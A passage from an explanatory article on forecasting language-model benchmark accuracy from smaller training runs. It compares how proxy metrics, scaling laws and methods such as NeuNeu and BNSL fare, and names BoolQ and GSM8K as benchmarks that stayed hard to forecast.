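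The team tested that missing step on six harder reasoning benchmarks, including the AIME mathematics competition. It fitted proxy metrics on checkpoints up to step 350,000 and forecast their values at about four times the compute. The average error was 3% of each metric's range during training. This suggests the metrics are fairly easy to extrapolate, but the team didn't combine the two steps to forecast accuracy on these benchmarks.

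Neither test used a ladder of different model sizes. Patel and colleagues leave open whether the power laws hold across sizes, and note that the best proxy metric differs between benchmarks and uses. Their strongest evidence with small models comes from ranking corpora, which doesn't require an accuracy forecast. A proxy metric computed on models of 4 million to 90 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would give the better 1-billion-parameter model in more than 85% of pairs, using about 0.001% of the larger model's compute. Ranking the corpora by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute to be right as often.

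### Benchmarks that stayed hard

Much of the apparent difficulty of forecasting ARC-Challenge seems to come from the forecasting method. Forecasts with task loss missed by more than ten points on OLMo 2, while C4 loss, Apple's direct law and NeuNeu each came within 1.5 points in at least one study. But general loss isn't a reliable fix, since it produced a 13.1-point error on OLMo-3-7B. Errors on HellaSwag vary just as much, from 0.3 points with a proxy metric to 10.5 with a sigmoid in compute, for the same model checkpoint.

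BoolQ is more likely to be hard to forecast by any method. NeuNeu missed it by 5.3 points even when given the first fifth of each run, only slightly better than a constant guess. BNSL, given the true future loss, missed by 5.2 points. On OLMo-3-7B, the best method still missed by 3.4 points. Accuracy on BoolQ also didn't rise steadily with scale in the OLMo 2 ladder models, so no method would have a steady trend to extrapolate from those scores.

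GSM8K also remained difficult for the direct approach. Apple's law missed it by 5.6 points and BNSL by 8.1, even though the training mixture included worked mathematics and the targets were at most 6.7 times larger than the fitted runs. The models had already reached about 58%, so a lack of detectable signal in the larger models can't explain the miss. Neither NeuNeu's tests nor the proxy metrics' accuracy forecasts included GSM8K or any other benchmark that requires the model to write out its answer, so their low average errors are weak evidence about the benchmarks where small models usually give the least signal.
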